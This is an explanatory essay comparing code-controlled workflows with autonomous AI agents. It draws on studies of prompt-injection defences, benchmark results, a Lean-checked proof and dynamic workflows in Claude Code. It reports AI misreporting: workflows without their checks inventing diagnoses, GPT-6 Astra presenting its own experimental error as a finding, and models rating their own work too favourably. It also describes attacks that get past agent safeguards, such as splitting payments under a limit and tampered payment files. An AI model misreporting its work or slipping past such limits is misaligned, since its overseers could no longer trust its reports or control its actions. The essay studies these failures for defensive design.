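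A system can recover some of the lost tasks by asking the user to approve a call that its policy would otherwise block. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons are unfair for this reason. They require the protected agent to finish without help but let the unprotected one do whatever it likes. Real products often ask before consequential actions, so the researchers counted approvals as well as completed tasks. These are their AgentDojo results with GPT-5:

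| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| The same agent with labels and policies | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

The totals are averages over repeated runs and cover only the tasks each agent completed. Prudentia, the researchers' own design, needed roughly one approval for every ten completed tasks. It tells the planning model about the labels and policies, so the model can look for a plan that complies with the policies. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten, but that answer authorises all ten jobs.

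FIDES and Prudentia both let the model choose its actions one at a time. They provide security by hiding untrusted values and checking labels before each call, rather than by requiring a complete program written beforehand. A developer can therefore limit an agent's permissions without fixing its control flow in advance.

The approval counts assume that a person would make the right decision every time. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and evidence suggests that many users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. Of those, the agent's actions received automatic approval in 80, and the prompt gave the user too little information in 31. Some users faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

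Asking less often may therefore make each question more useful. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Code's approval prompts fell by 84% once the agent could act freely inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what commands can reach.

But a person can only stop actions the system submits for approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a policy that limited single payments but not their total. Splitting a payment into smaller ones got past the policy every time, and adding a limit on the total closed the gap completely. The refund agent's £50 limit had the same gap.

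### What permission leaves undecided

A limit on permissions is valuable because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so it holds even if the model is misled, mistaken or misaligned. In the refund workflow, the model reads an untrusted message from a customer who stands to gain from its decision. However persuasive the message is, it can lead to only one refund for one order, and a member of staff checks any refund above £50. If the shop handles 200 complaints about faulty goods in a week, it can't pay out more than £10,000 without review.

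The limit depends only on the amount of a refund, so it doesn't determine whether a slight leak deserves £45. Lowering the limit to £5 would cut the weekly maximum to £1,000, but it would block good refunds as well as bad ones, and customers with badly broken kettles would have to wait for staff.

Labels have the same weakness. Garby and colleagues' agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attack runs, and both failures involved a task in which the user asks the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file. If someone has altered the file, the agent can use the right tool in the permitted way and still pay the wrong person. A policy could forbid payments based on untrusted files, but that would also block legitimate payments. Telling the two apart requires judging what the file says. CaMeL's designers encountered the same case and excluded it from the threats their system addresses.

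Kolluri and colleagues likewise say that policy checks can replace human approval for security but can't catch a model that invents a fact or misunderstands the task. Code can restrict a model to permitted actions, but it can't ensure that the model chooses well among them.

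## What fixed control costs when the steps are known

CaMeL fails some tasks partly because its planning model must write a whole program before it has read anything. A developer who has seen the same kind of task many times can avoid that problem by writing the control flow once, testing it and reusing it. A fixed workflow is therefore most likely to match an autonomous agent on familiar work, such as translating old programs or checking a travel plan against a list of rules.

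### How to measure the cost

To measure how much performance an agent loses under fixed control, where code decides what happens next, researchers should run the same model on the same tasks with the same prompts and tools, and change only whether code or the model makes that decision. Most published scores don't allow this comparison. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, leaves out benchmark results, arguing that they mix the effect of the scaffold with those of the model, the prompts and incidental settings such as spending limits. Starace's GAIA study had a similar problem because its scaffolds used different tools.

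Even in a controlled experiment, researchers have to decide how much computation each system may use. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) distinguishes comparisons that give every system the same amount from those that let each system use as much as it naturally would. A workflow often uses less computation per run, so an equal amount would let it make extra attempts.

Knowledge is harder to hold constant because a workflow's code contains its developer's understanding of the task, such as which rule to check first. If both systems get identical prompts, the agent may know less, and anyone comparing them will then mistake the effect of missing knowledge for an effect of the agent's freedom.

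The result also depends on the measure. Suppose two systems each translate ten programs, and each program has 100 tests:

| Who holds control | Results | Average tests passed | Programs that pass every test | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Eight programs pass 100 tests, two pass 90 | 98% | 80% | 90% |
| The model | Nine programs pass 100 tests, one passes 50 | 95% | 90% | 50% |

The model delivers more finished programs, but code does better on the other two measures because its failures are milder.

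### Translating COBOL

In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) came close to running the ideal experiment and found this pattern. They used a standard suite of 382 programs in COBOL, a decades-old programming language that banks and governments still rely on. The programs average about 1,200 lines, and their tests have known answers.

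Both arrangements used the same models, prompts and tools. When code held control, it applied the model's translation, validated it and tested it in a fixed order, with a limited number of retries. When the model held control, it chose the tools and their order, decided how to repair failures and decided when to stop. Lwin and Kumar repeated each translation with different random seeds:

| Model | Who holds control | Average tests passed | Runs that pass every test | Fifth percentile of tests passed | Average of the worst tenth of runs |
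|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | The model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Code | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | The model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 93.4% |

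Code control does better than model control on every measure except the share of runs that pass every test, where model control is ahead by 1.6, 2.7 and 3.4 percentage points. These differences are larger when measured as a reduction in failed runs. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 90 runs in 1,000 fail at least one test under code control and 63 under model control, which is 30% fewer.

The table also indicates how badly the failed runs did. A fully passing run scores 100%, so any shortfall in the average must come from failed runs. Under code control, failed runs pass between 65% and 70% of their tests. Under model control, they pass 56% with Sonnet, 43% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 55% with Grok. An agent that can choose its own repairs apparently completes some translations that the fixed process would leave unfinished, but its failures are worse.

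Lwin and Kumar define the last two columns for each program over its repeated runs, then average across programs. The columns therefore show how much worse a program's bad runs are than its usual ones, and give little information about the hardest programs. The fifth percentile is never more than 1.7 points below the average, probably because the same programs fail repeatedly. If failures occurred at random, the gap would be much wider, because roughly one run in ten fails and a failed run loses at least 30% of its tests.

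That affects how much a cheaper workflow is worth. Model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, as code control. On the more complex groups of programs, it often took 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, compared with about 400,000 to 700,000 under code control. A bank could spend the savings on a second attempt at every failed translation. If failures were independent, this would raise GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's success rate under code control from 91% to about 99%, compared with 93.7% under model control. If the same programs keep failing, a second attempt would recover far fewer. Lwin and Kumar didn't compare the two approaches at equal budgets.

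Lwin and Kumar's abstract says that fixed control saves money "without reducing translation quality". The average score is 0.2 to 0.5 points higher with code, but the share of complete translations is lower. Most buyers would probably care more about the complete ones, since nobody can use a payroll program that fails a third of its tests. The milder failures still have some value if a programmer can repair them more quickly. The body of the paper does describe this trade-off.

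The differences are small, and the paper gives neither the number of repeat runs nor any margins of error. In a second table, which counts tests passed, the totals don't match the rows. But each difference goes in the same direction for all three models, so chance is a less likely explanation.

### Knowing a rule and enforcing it

Workflows can have a much larger advantage when they also contain extra knowledge. For *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) spent about six weeks building workflows by hand for 19 tasks, including medical calculations, tax rules and scheduling. They compared these with an ordinary agent loop using the same model (DeepSeek-V3.1) and tools. The workflows averaged 0.64 for correctness and cost $0.70 per 100 examples, while the loop averaged 0.56 and cost $1.66. The loop still did better on seven of the tasks.

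The researchers tuned each workflow on practice examples but gave the loop a default prompt without the workflow's procedure. A side result suggests that the procedure matters even when no code enforces it. With a single model call and no tools, hand-written prompts averaged 0.56 when they could suggest steps and 0.50 when they could not. The prompts that could suggest steps did as well on average as the agent loop.

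Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, also found large gains from written procedures. Their code keeps a list of subtasks and gives them to the model one at a time, and the model chooses its actions within each. With this help, models of 20 and 70 billion parameters sometimes beat a 120-billion-parameter model that worked without it. Here too, the model both receives knowledge and loses some control, so it is unclear which change helped.

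In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to separate control from intelligence by having an expert write the workflow as a program, called a blueprint. In one step, code removes every restaurant already in the itinerary from a list, and the model chooses from the rest, so it can't book the same restaurant twice.

Their main test was TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a system plans trips that must satisfy a user's explicit requests, such as a budget, and commonsense rules, such as ending in the city where the trip began. All the systems used Claude Sonnet 4:

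| System | Plans that meet every commonsense rule | Plans that meet every explicit request | Plans that meet both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, the ordinary agent loop | 16.5% | 39.1% | 10.4% |
| A multi-agent system from Google | 31.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| Blueprint | 54.4% | 38.9% | 35.6% |

The blueprint's advantage comes from the commonsense rules, which it enforces in code. It has fewer checks for explicit requests, and it did slightly worse than Google's system on those requests.

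To test whether the blueprint scored higher only because it contained more information, Qiu and colleagues added all its rules to the other systems' prompts and ran 100 of the tasks. ReAct scored 17.0, Google's system 24.5 and the blueprint 37.2. Most of the gap remained, which supports their view that a model can break a rule even when it has been given that rule.

The figures have serious problems. Qiu and colleagues say they used 1,000 queries, but the blueprint's percentages match whole numbers out of 180, the size of a separate validation set. For instance, 35.6% is 64 out of 180. Google's 18.0% doesn't fit 180 queries, so the table may compare results from different sets. The paper also reports only 11 commonsense violations by the blueprint, which is impossible if 46% of its plans break at least one commonsense rule. The 100-task test supposedly reports the average share of rules satisfied,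 but on that measure ReAct's main results would give about 62, even without the added rules. Code enforcement very likely helps, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much.

### Removing the checks

Qiu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, also describe two blueprints in daily use. One diagnoses Java servers that have run out of memory. It has to copy the server's memory, which briefly freezes the server, so code blocks this step while the server is still handling customers' requests. Before the team added this check, about six incidents a quarter involved copying memory from a live server, and afterwards none did. The other blueprint investigates crashes in an Android app, and its share of false alarms fell from about 30% to 8%. These figures are company records from before and after a change, so other improvements may have contributed.

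The researchers then removed individual checks in controlled runs. When the Java workflow no longer checked that the memory analysis had found anything, it diagnosed an empty result and reported a made-up memory leak. The Android workflow, without its check that the code's history contained a likely cause, attributed the failure to a file that didn't exist. An agent without a blueprint had made the same kind of confident error.

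Both workflows still ran their steps in the prescribed order when this happened, so the order alone did not prevent invented diagnoses. An autonomous agent's tools can include similar checks, like the refund tool's £50 limit. The advantage of a workflow is that its developer knows exactly when each check will run and what evidence should exist by then.

### Software repair since 2024

One of the best-known successes for fixed control came from repairing software. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the complicated coding agents of the time were necessary. They built a process with three fixed stages:

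1. Localisation: the model reads the bug report and a list of the project's files. It picks suspicious files, then functions or classes, then the places to edit. A search by similarity adds files the model may have missed.
2. Repair: the model writes several possible patches.
3. Validation: the model writes tests that reproduce the bug. Code runs these and the project's existing tests, ranks the patches and submits the best one.

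Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, for about $0.70 per bug. No open-source agent had done better. On SWE-bench Verified, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists GPT-4o at 38.8% with Agentless and 23.2% with SWE-agent, a model-led loop. The two results may have used different settings, but in 2024 there was little sign that fixed control hurt performance.

By mid-2025 the order had reversed, and models scored higher without a fixed workflow. Atlas Cloud's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, which reproduces a developer's published results, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.2% on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless. Hugging Face's *kimi k2 instruct 0905* reports 72.7% for the same model without that restriction. The first version of the Kimi K2 model scored 51.8% with Agentless and 65.8% without it. These gaps overstate how much fixed control lowers scores, because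 the Agentless scores come from a single patch without the testing stage. But even the best fixed workflow of September 2025, *Kimi-Dev* (2025), reached only 60.4%.

*Kimi-Dev* plausibly suggests that fixed workflows do poorly when a repair needs several rounds of changes. *OmniCode* (2026) found something similar when it ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in SWE-agent and in Aider, which it treats as a fixed pipeline. SWE-agent did better in most programming languages and on most types of task, and *OmniCode* suggests that the pipeline is poorly suited to trial and error.

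Model-led agents have since come close to solving benchmarks of this kind. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 systems on 642 software tasks in October 2026. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest completed 87.2%. All 11 used model-led loops, so the study doesn't show how much worse a fixed pipeline would do. A pipeline could raise the best agent's success rate by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the main reasons to use one for these tasks are lower cost and more predictable behaviour.

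Dan and colleagues also ran three open-weight models in three different loops. The choice of loop explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 32% for the choice of task. It had a much larger effect on token use for one model, Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one loop and 2.6 million in another. Keeping token use low therefore doesn't always require putting code in control.

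Repairing a bug still involves finding it, fixing it and testing the fix, as it did in 2024, but models have become much better at using a failed test to work out that they were looking in the wrong place. A pipeline that finishes locating the bug before it tries a repair can't benefit from this. So a developer who knows the stages of a task also needs to ask whether later stages will often change the results of earlier ones.

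### Known stages and automatic checks

Customs classification may suit a fixed order better, because the tariff is a hierarchy of chapters, headings and subheadings. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a six-stage workflow that follows this hierarchy. On 632 products, its first choice was the right four-digit heading 75.0% of the time and the right six-digit code 64.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a model-led agent for comparison, but they cite one that scored 46.8% on the harder task of producing ten-digit codes.

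Their error analysis is more useful here. In 102 of the 158 wrong headings, the model had the right heading among its candidates but ranked another first, even though the workflow had brought it to the right decision and supplied the relevant rules.

In all these studies, someone could list the main stages in advance and code could grade the result. This helps a workflow because its developer can write sensible steps and it can often use automatic checks to decide whether to retry. Lwin and Kumar say this structure may amplify the benefits of code control. They also say their test suite leaves out the databases and other systems that real COBOL programs depend on.

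TravelPlanner is an extreme case because the blueprint contains the same rules that the official grader applies. A travel agent has no complete list of the rules a customer will use to judge a plan. A customer might reject a plan with three early mornings in a row, but a blueprint would allow it unless someone had thought to forbid it. The evidence therefore supports fixed control for tasks with a stable order and good checks, but provides much less information about tasks whose stages nobody knows yet.

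The running costs above exclude the work of writing the workflow. The two Alibaba blueprints are only 290 and 332 lines long, but someone had to understand the procedure before writing them. A bank with thousands of COBOL programs to translate can easily justify that effort, but if it has only one, letting an agent use 3.5 times as many tokens may well be cheaper.

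## What happens as tasks become open-ended

A developer can list the stages of translating a COBOL program because people have translated many of them before. In *The new science of management decision*, Simon (1960), an economist and one of the founders of AI research, called a decision programmed if it comes up often enough for an organisation to have a definite procedure for it. A nonprogrammed decision is new, has no clear structure, or matters too much to leave to routine. Simon treated the two as ends of a continuum, and a decision can move along it. For example, deciding what to refund a customer who gives three reasons is nonprogrammed until the shop writes a rule that code can apply.

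Open-ended tasks are full of nonprogrammed decisions. Suppose a company wants to know why its customers are leaving. A developer builds a workflow that exports the cancellations, has a model sort the customers' stated reasons, counts them and drafts a report. The task can outrun this workflow in several ways:

- Unforeseen situations: half the cancellations might come from a single reseller whose contract has ended, and the workflow has no step for resellers.
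- Steps that depend on findings: if cancellations jumped in March, the next step is to find out what changed in March. If they all came from one country, it is to look at how customers there pay.
- Unclear success: most customers may blame the price, but people often give price as a polite excuse, and no test shows when the explanation is good enough.

A task can have some of these features without the others. Fixing a bug in a large program may take many unpredictable steps, but tests can show when the bug is gone. Designing a poster takes roughly the same steps each time, though two clients may disagree about whether the poster is any good.

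### How often a workflow runs out of paths

A short calculation shows why long tasks are hard to plan for. If each step has a probability u of meeting a case the developer didn't foresee, and the steps are independent, a run of n steps stays on its written paths with probability (1 − u)^n:

| Chance of an unforeseen case at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
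| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.2% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

A developer who foresees 98% of cases at each step can build a reasonably dependable five-step workflow. For a 50-step workflow to be equally dependable, unforeseen cases would have to be ten times rarer at each step.

The formula is the same as for compounding errors, but here the model and the code may carry out every step correctly and the code may still have no branch for what they find. A better model inside the steps therefore doesn't improve these figures.

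The 2% rate is only an illustration, and the independence assumption is probably too pessimistic. Unforeseen cases tend to cluster, because an unusual customer can cause them at several steps. At a 2% rate, a 50-step run meets one unforeseen case on average. If these cases came in groups of five, about 82% of runs would meet none, and the rest would meet five or more.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that the workflow will detect cases that don't fit its categories. A model that has to choose among "price", "service" and "competitor" will assign the reseller's customers to one of them, and the workflow will then produce a neat report with the wrong answer. An "other" label helps, but the model still has to recognise which cases belong there.

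### What to do with an unforeseen case

A developer can have a workflow stop and ask a person when it detects a case it has no branch for. This is often the right choice for rare cases with serious consequences. But if a company runs a 50-step workflow 200 times a week and 2% of steps raise a question, people will get about 200 questions a week, and people who get that many stop reading them carefully.

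The developer can also add a branch. How well this works depends on how often the same kinds of unforeseen cases recur. Suppose half of the 2% comes from one common kind of case and the other half from 100 rare kinds. One new branch for the common kind raises the share of 50-step runs that stay on the written paths from 36% to 61%. Ten more branches, each for a rare kind, raise it only to 64%. In a refund process, a few kinds probably account for most unforeseen cases, so the developer can write branches for them. In an investigation into why customers leave, the same kind may hardly ever recur, so new branches would help less.

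The remaining option is to hand the case to the model. Many developers do this with a catch-all branch, so that the program works roughly like this:

```
repeat up to 50 times:
    if a written branch fits the case: run it
    otherwise: run the action that the model chooses
```

When 2% of steps fall through to the last line, the model chooses one action in 50, and the system is still a workflow. But an unplanned action often leads to another unforeseen situation. If one unforeseen situation makes another 90% likely at the next step, the model will choose about one action in six on a long task. As the task becomes more open-ended, the written branches fit less often. When none of them fits, the model chooses every action in a loop limited to 50 rounds, which makes the system an autonomous agent. Qi and colleagues concede almost the same thing when they let the model choose each step of an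 exploratory task.

At that point, the developer can still limit the number of rounds and restrict what the tools can do, but the code no longer specifies how to do the task.

A workflow gradually stops fitting its task as the task becomes more open-ended. A developer could measure this by recording how often the workflow runs its catch-all branch, which handles cases the other branches don't cover. The workflow fits the task if the catch-all branch rarely runs, but if it runs at most steps, the other branches mainly add maintenance work.

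### Rules for an open-ended search

Choosing training data for an AI model is fairly open-ended, and no single selection rule works best everywhere. A practitioner proposes a rule, trains a model on the examples it selects, checks the model's scores and revises the rule. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this job to coding agents and varied how much guidance the agents received.

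In the main experiment, an agent picked 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Each session allowed ten attempts. Code checked each selection, trained the model with a fixed recipe and returned its scores on eight benchmarks, so the agent could change only the data.

The model's average score was 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) was given an open instruction that let it choose its own method for selecting data, and the model trained on its selection averaged 33.7. That is 59% of the gain from training on the whole pool, with 1.5% of the data. The best of ten random selections reached 32.5, and the better of two published methods designed for this task reached 33.3.

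But it searched narrowly. Once it had a rule that worked, it mostly adjusted the proportions of data from different sources. Kang and colleagues tried four kinds of guidance to change this:

| Guidance | Average score | Best session | Attempts with a new type of rule | Shallow attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open instruction only | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 47% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 46% |
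| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 37% |
| Must justify each attempt with evidence | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 9% |
| Must adapt a published method each time | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 0% |

A language model judged which attempts were new or shallow, so the last two columns are approximate.

Optional advice changed what the agent wrote in its plans more than what it did. The strictest guidance produced the best single result. Under that guidance, the agent's first five adaptations of published methods scored below random selection. The sixth picked the examples that the untrained model predicted worst, and scored 33.7. The ninth used the same idea but removed the noisiest examples, and scored 34.9, which beat both published methods even when those methods used ten times as much data. Without the strict guidance, an agent would probably have gone back to adjusting proportions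 long before the sixth attempt. The guidance made the agent explore more, contrary to the usual worry that structure limits exploration.

The evidence for a general benefit is weaker. The other strict rule, justifying each attempt, lowered the average by 0.8 points, even though it made the agent's reasoning look much better. Adapting papers raised the average by only 0.3 points, while sessions under that rule ranged from 32.6 to 34.9. But a smaller test with OpenAI's Codex produced the same ranking for the three conditions it covered, with 34.3 for adapting papers, 33.5 for the open instruction and 33.0 for justifying each attempt.

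Kang and colleagues conclude that heavier scaffolds can improve performance while reducing autonomy. They want researchers to report where a scaffold falls on a scale from an open instruction, through broad prompts and lists of skills, to a scripted pipeline. The proposal is sensible, but they didn't measure autonomy or test a scripted pipeline. Their rules were text in a prompt, and the agent still chose the method and wrote the code under all of them. The study therefore gives some support to rules about how to search, but no evidence for having code choose the steps.

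The agent also benefited from getting a score after every attempt. Kang and colleagues could leave the method unspecified because they had set the test in advance.

### Fixing the test instead of the path

A developer can apply the same idea more strictly by letting the model use any method but accepting the result only if it passes a check that the model can't change. Exit conditions for a coding agent work this way, though the clearest example comes from mathematics.

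The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof came without a paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof in Lean.

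Mathematicians had been looking for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for more than 160 years, so nobody could have written out the steps in advance. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof's validity doesn't depend on how much of the route either of them chose, or how many dead ends they tried.

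The check took about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it had four parts:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
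4. Several proof checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted every step.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker examined the roughly 1.5 million definitions and results the theorems rely on and found no errors.

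Only the first of the four parts needed human judgment. A proof checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so someone had to decide that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. But experts could do this once, for a short piece of text, before anyone had a proof, and nobody had to judge the 17 million lines.

A fixed test can give as strong a guarantee as any fixed workflow while letting the model direct itself, but only under two conditions that most tasks don't meet. The first is that mistakes along the way do no harm. A failed attempt at a proof wastes some computing time, but an agent reorganising a company's live database could email the wrong customers and still pass the final test. Developers can sometimes prevent such harm by having the agent work on a copy.

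The other condition is that the test covers what people want. Lean can establish that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also want to understand why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with help from AI models. The 22 November version was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen intermediate statements that it didn't fully prove. No program can check whether such a guide explains the proof well.

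### Work that no program can check

Most open-ended work is more like writing the guide than checking the proof. To measure how well AI does such work, researchers usually have to rely on people or on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that good work should meet.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

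The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities.

A developer who has seen this mistake can easily write a check for it, such as stopping the experiment if more than 5% of runs come back empty. This adds another branch, but it won't catch the next mistake in experimental design. A fixed workflow for pilot experiments would still need a model to choose the settings and interpret the results, unless the developer did both in advance for every experiment.

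Epoch repeated the exercise a few weeks later with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard. But there has been some progress. Hong, Burnham and Bye had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try.

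Other tests give a similar picture:

| Test | Who or what judges the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index: freelance projects such as architecture, animation and web apps | People, who compare it with a professional's work | Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects |
| AA-Briefcase: 91 office tasks that draw on weeks of emails, chats and data | A rubric | Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of tasks |

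The first result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Eight months earlier, when the index came out, the best agent had managed only 2.5%. The second comes from The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, which adds that no model met even half of the criteria on 31 of the tasks. Requiring every criterion is demanding, because a model that met each of 20 independent criteria 90% of the time would meet all of them on only 12% of tasks.

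The rise on the Remote Labor Index comes from more than better models. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a loop in which a second AI agent criticises the work as a demanding client might, and the first agent then revises it. The critic substitutes for the acceptance test that freelance work lacks, but people still rejected more than four-fifths of the projects. The center hasn't separated the critic's effect from that of the newer models.

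Hughes and Alexander (2026) found the same divide within data science. They tested models on 40 complete projects. Most recent models did well on the structured parts, but they differed considerably on the parts that needed judgment.

None of these studies compares an autonomous agent with a fixed workflow on the same tasks. They show that current agents often do open-ended work badly, but not that a workflow would do it better. A workflow's developer would also lack a reliable test, and would have to guess the steps as well.

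The studies may make open-ended work look easier than it is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of paid work, including the Remote Labor Index, and found that the tasks were fairly well defined and self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A benchmark task comes with a brief and the necessary files, whereas at work somebody has to decide whether the task is worth doing and find out what the client really wants.

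At present, a person usually decides what happens next, and the model fills in some of the steps. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites the group's polling, in which people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task. In effect, the person supplies the workflow's control flow and can handle unforeseen cases by changing the plan.

### Who supplied the direction

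When people and agents share an open-ended search, it can be very hard to tell afterwards who directed it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the account. He called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had already told The New York Times that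 it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

Both accounts could be largely accurate. The agents may have chosen every database query while people chose the databases, described what an interesting result would look like and picked one lead out of many. A complete log of the agents' actions would show 21 hours of independent work in either case. An investigator would also need the prompts, any earlier searches that led nowhere, and people's reasons for pursuing this result over others to find out where the direction came from.

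The same uncertainty applies to the Riemann proof, since Alpöge guided part of the search, but there it affects only who gets credit for the proof. The enzyme system has no equivalent of Lean, the software used to check proofs. Biologists can confirm that the DNA sequences exist, but they will need laboratory experiments to learn what the system does, and no experiment can show whose idea it was to look there.

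## When the model writes its own workflow

When nobody can list a task's steps in advance, a model can write the workflow after seeing the task. Ordinary code then controls what runs next, but a model wrote that code. For security, CaMeL's planning model writes the workflow before reading any outside text. Coding agents now write workflows mainly to organise large jobs.

### Dynamic workflows in Claude Code

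Anthropic added dynamic workflows to Claude Code in late May 2026. The user describes a task, Claude writes a short JavaScript program for it, and separate software called the runtime executes the program. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* includes a script that searches a website's code for missing login checks. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
files  = agent("List every .ts file under src/routes/.")
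audits = for each file in files:
             agent("Audit this file for missing authentication checks.")
return the audits that finished
```

Each call to `agent` starts a subagent, which is a separate run of the model with its own conversation and tools. The script controls which subagents run and in what order. Each subagent decides how to search its file, what counts as a missing check and when it has finished.

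Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains why Claude should write such a script instead of doing the whole job in one conversation. In a long conversation, Claude may stop after 35 of the 50 items in a security review, judge its own findings too favorably, or gradually lose track of its instructions. A loop in code won't stop early, and the script can assign the checking to a subagent that didn't do the work.

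But the loop covers only the files on its list, and a model wrote the list. If the website has 80 route files and the first subagent finds 77, the script will audit those 77 and return a report that looks complete. The script can't list the files itself, because the runtime gives it no access to files or the command line. *Claude Code dynamic workflows*, an independent analysis, points out that Claude has to use a subagent for this or find the files before the script starts. The script's last line also drops any audit that ended in a fatal error, so that file is missing from the results.

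The runtime enforces some limits whatever script Claude writes. A run can start at most 1,000 subagents, with 16 working at once by default. The script can't read the clock or generate random numbers, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls. If the script specifies a format for a subagent's answer, the runtime checks the answer and gives up after five failed attempts. The subagents' actions go through the same permission checks as any other action in Claude Code.

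Code controls each run, but Claude still makes decisions between scripts. With the ultracode setting, it decides which tasks need a workflow and may run several in a row for one request, such as one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) proposes removing this outer loop too, so that a program written by the model does all the orchestration.

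Before a workflow runs, Claude Code can show the user the planned phases and let them read the script or cancel. It saves every script to a file, which the user can edit and relaunch. During a run, the user can open any subagent to see its prompt, recent actions and result, and can stop it. In manual mode, Claude Code normally asks for approval before every run. In auto mode, which Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends, it asks only before the first run, or never if ultracode is on. So users who follow the recommendation can run most scripts without anyone reading them first.

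### Porting Bun to Rust

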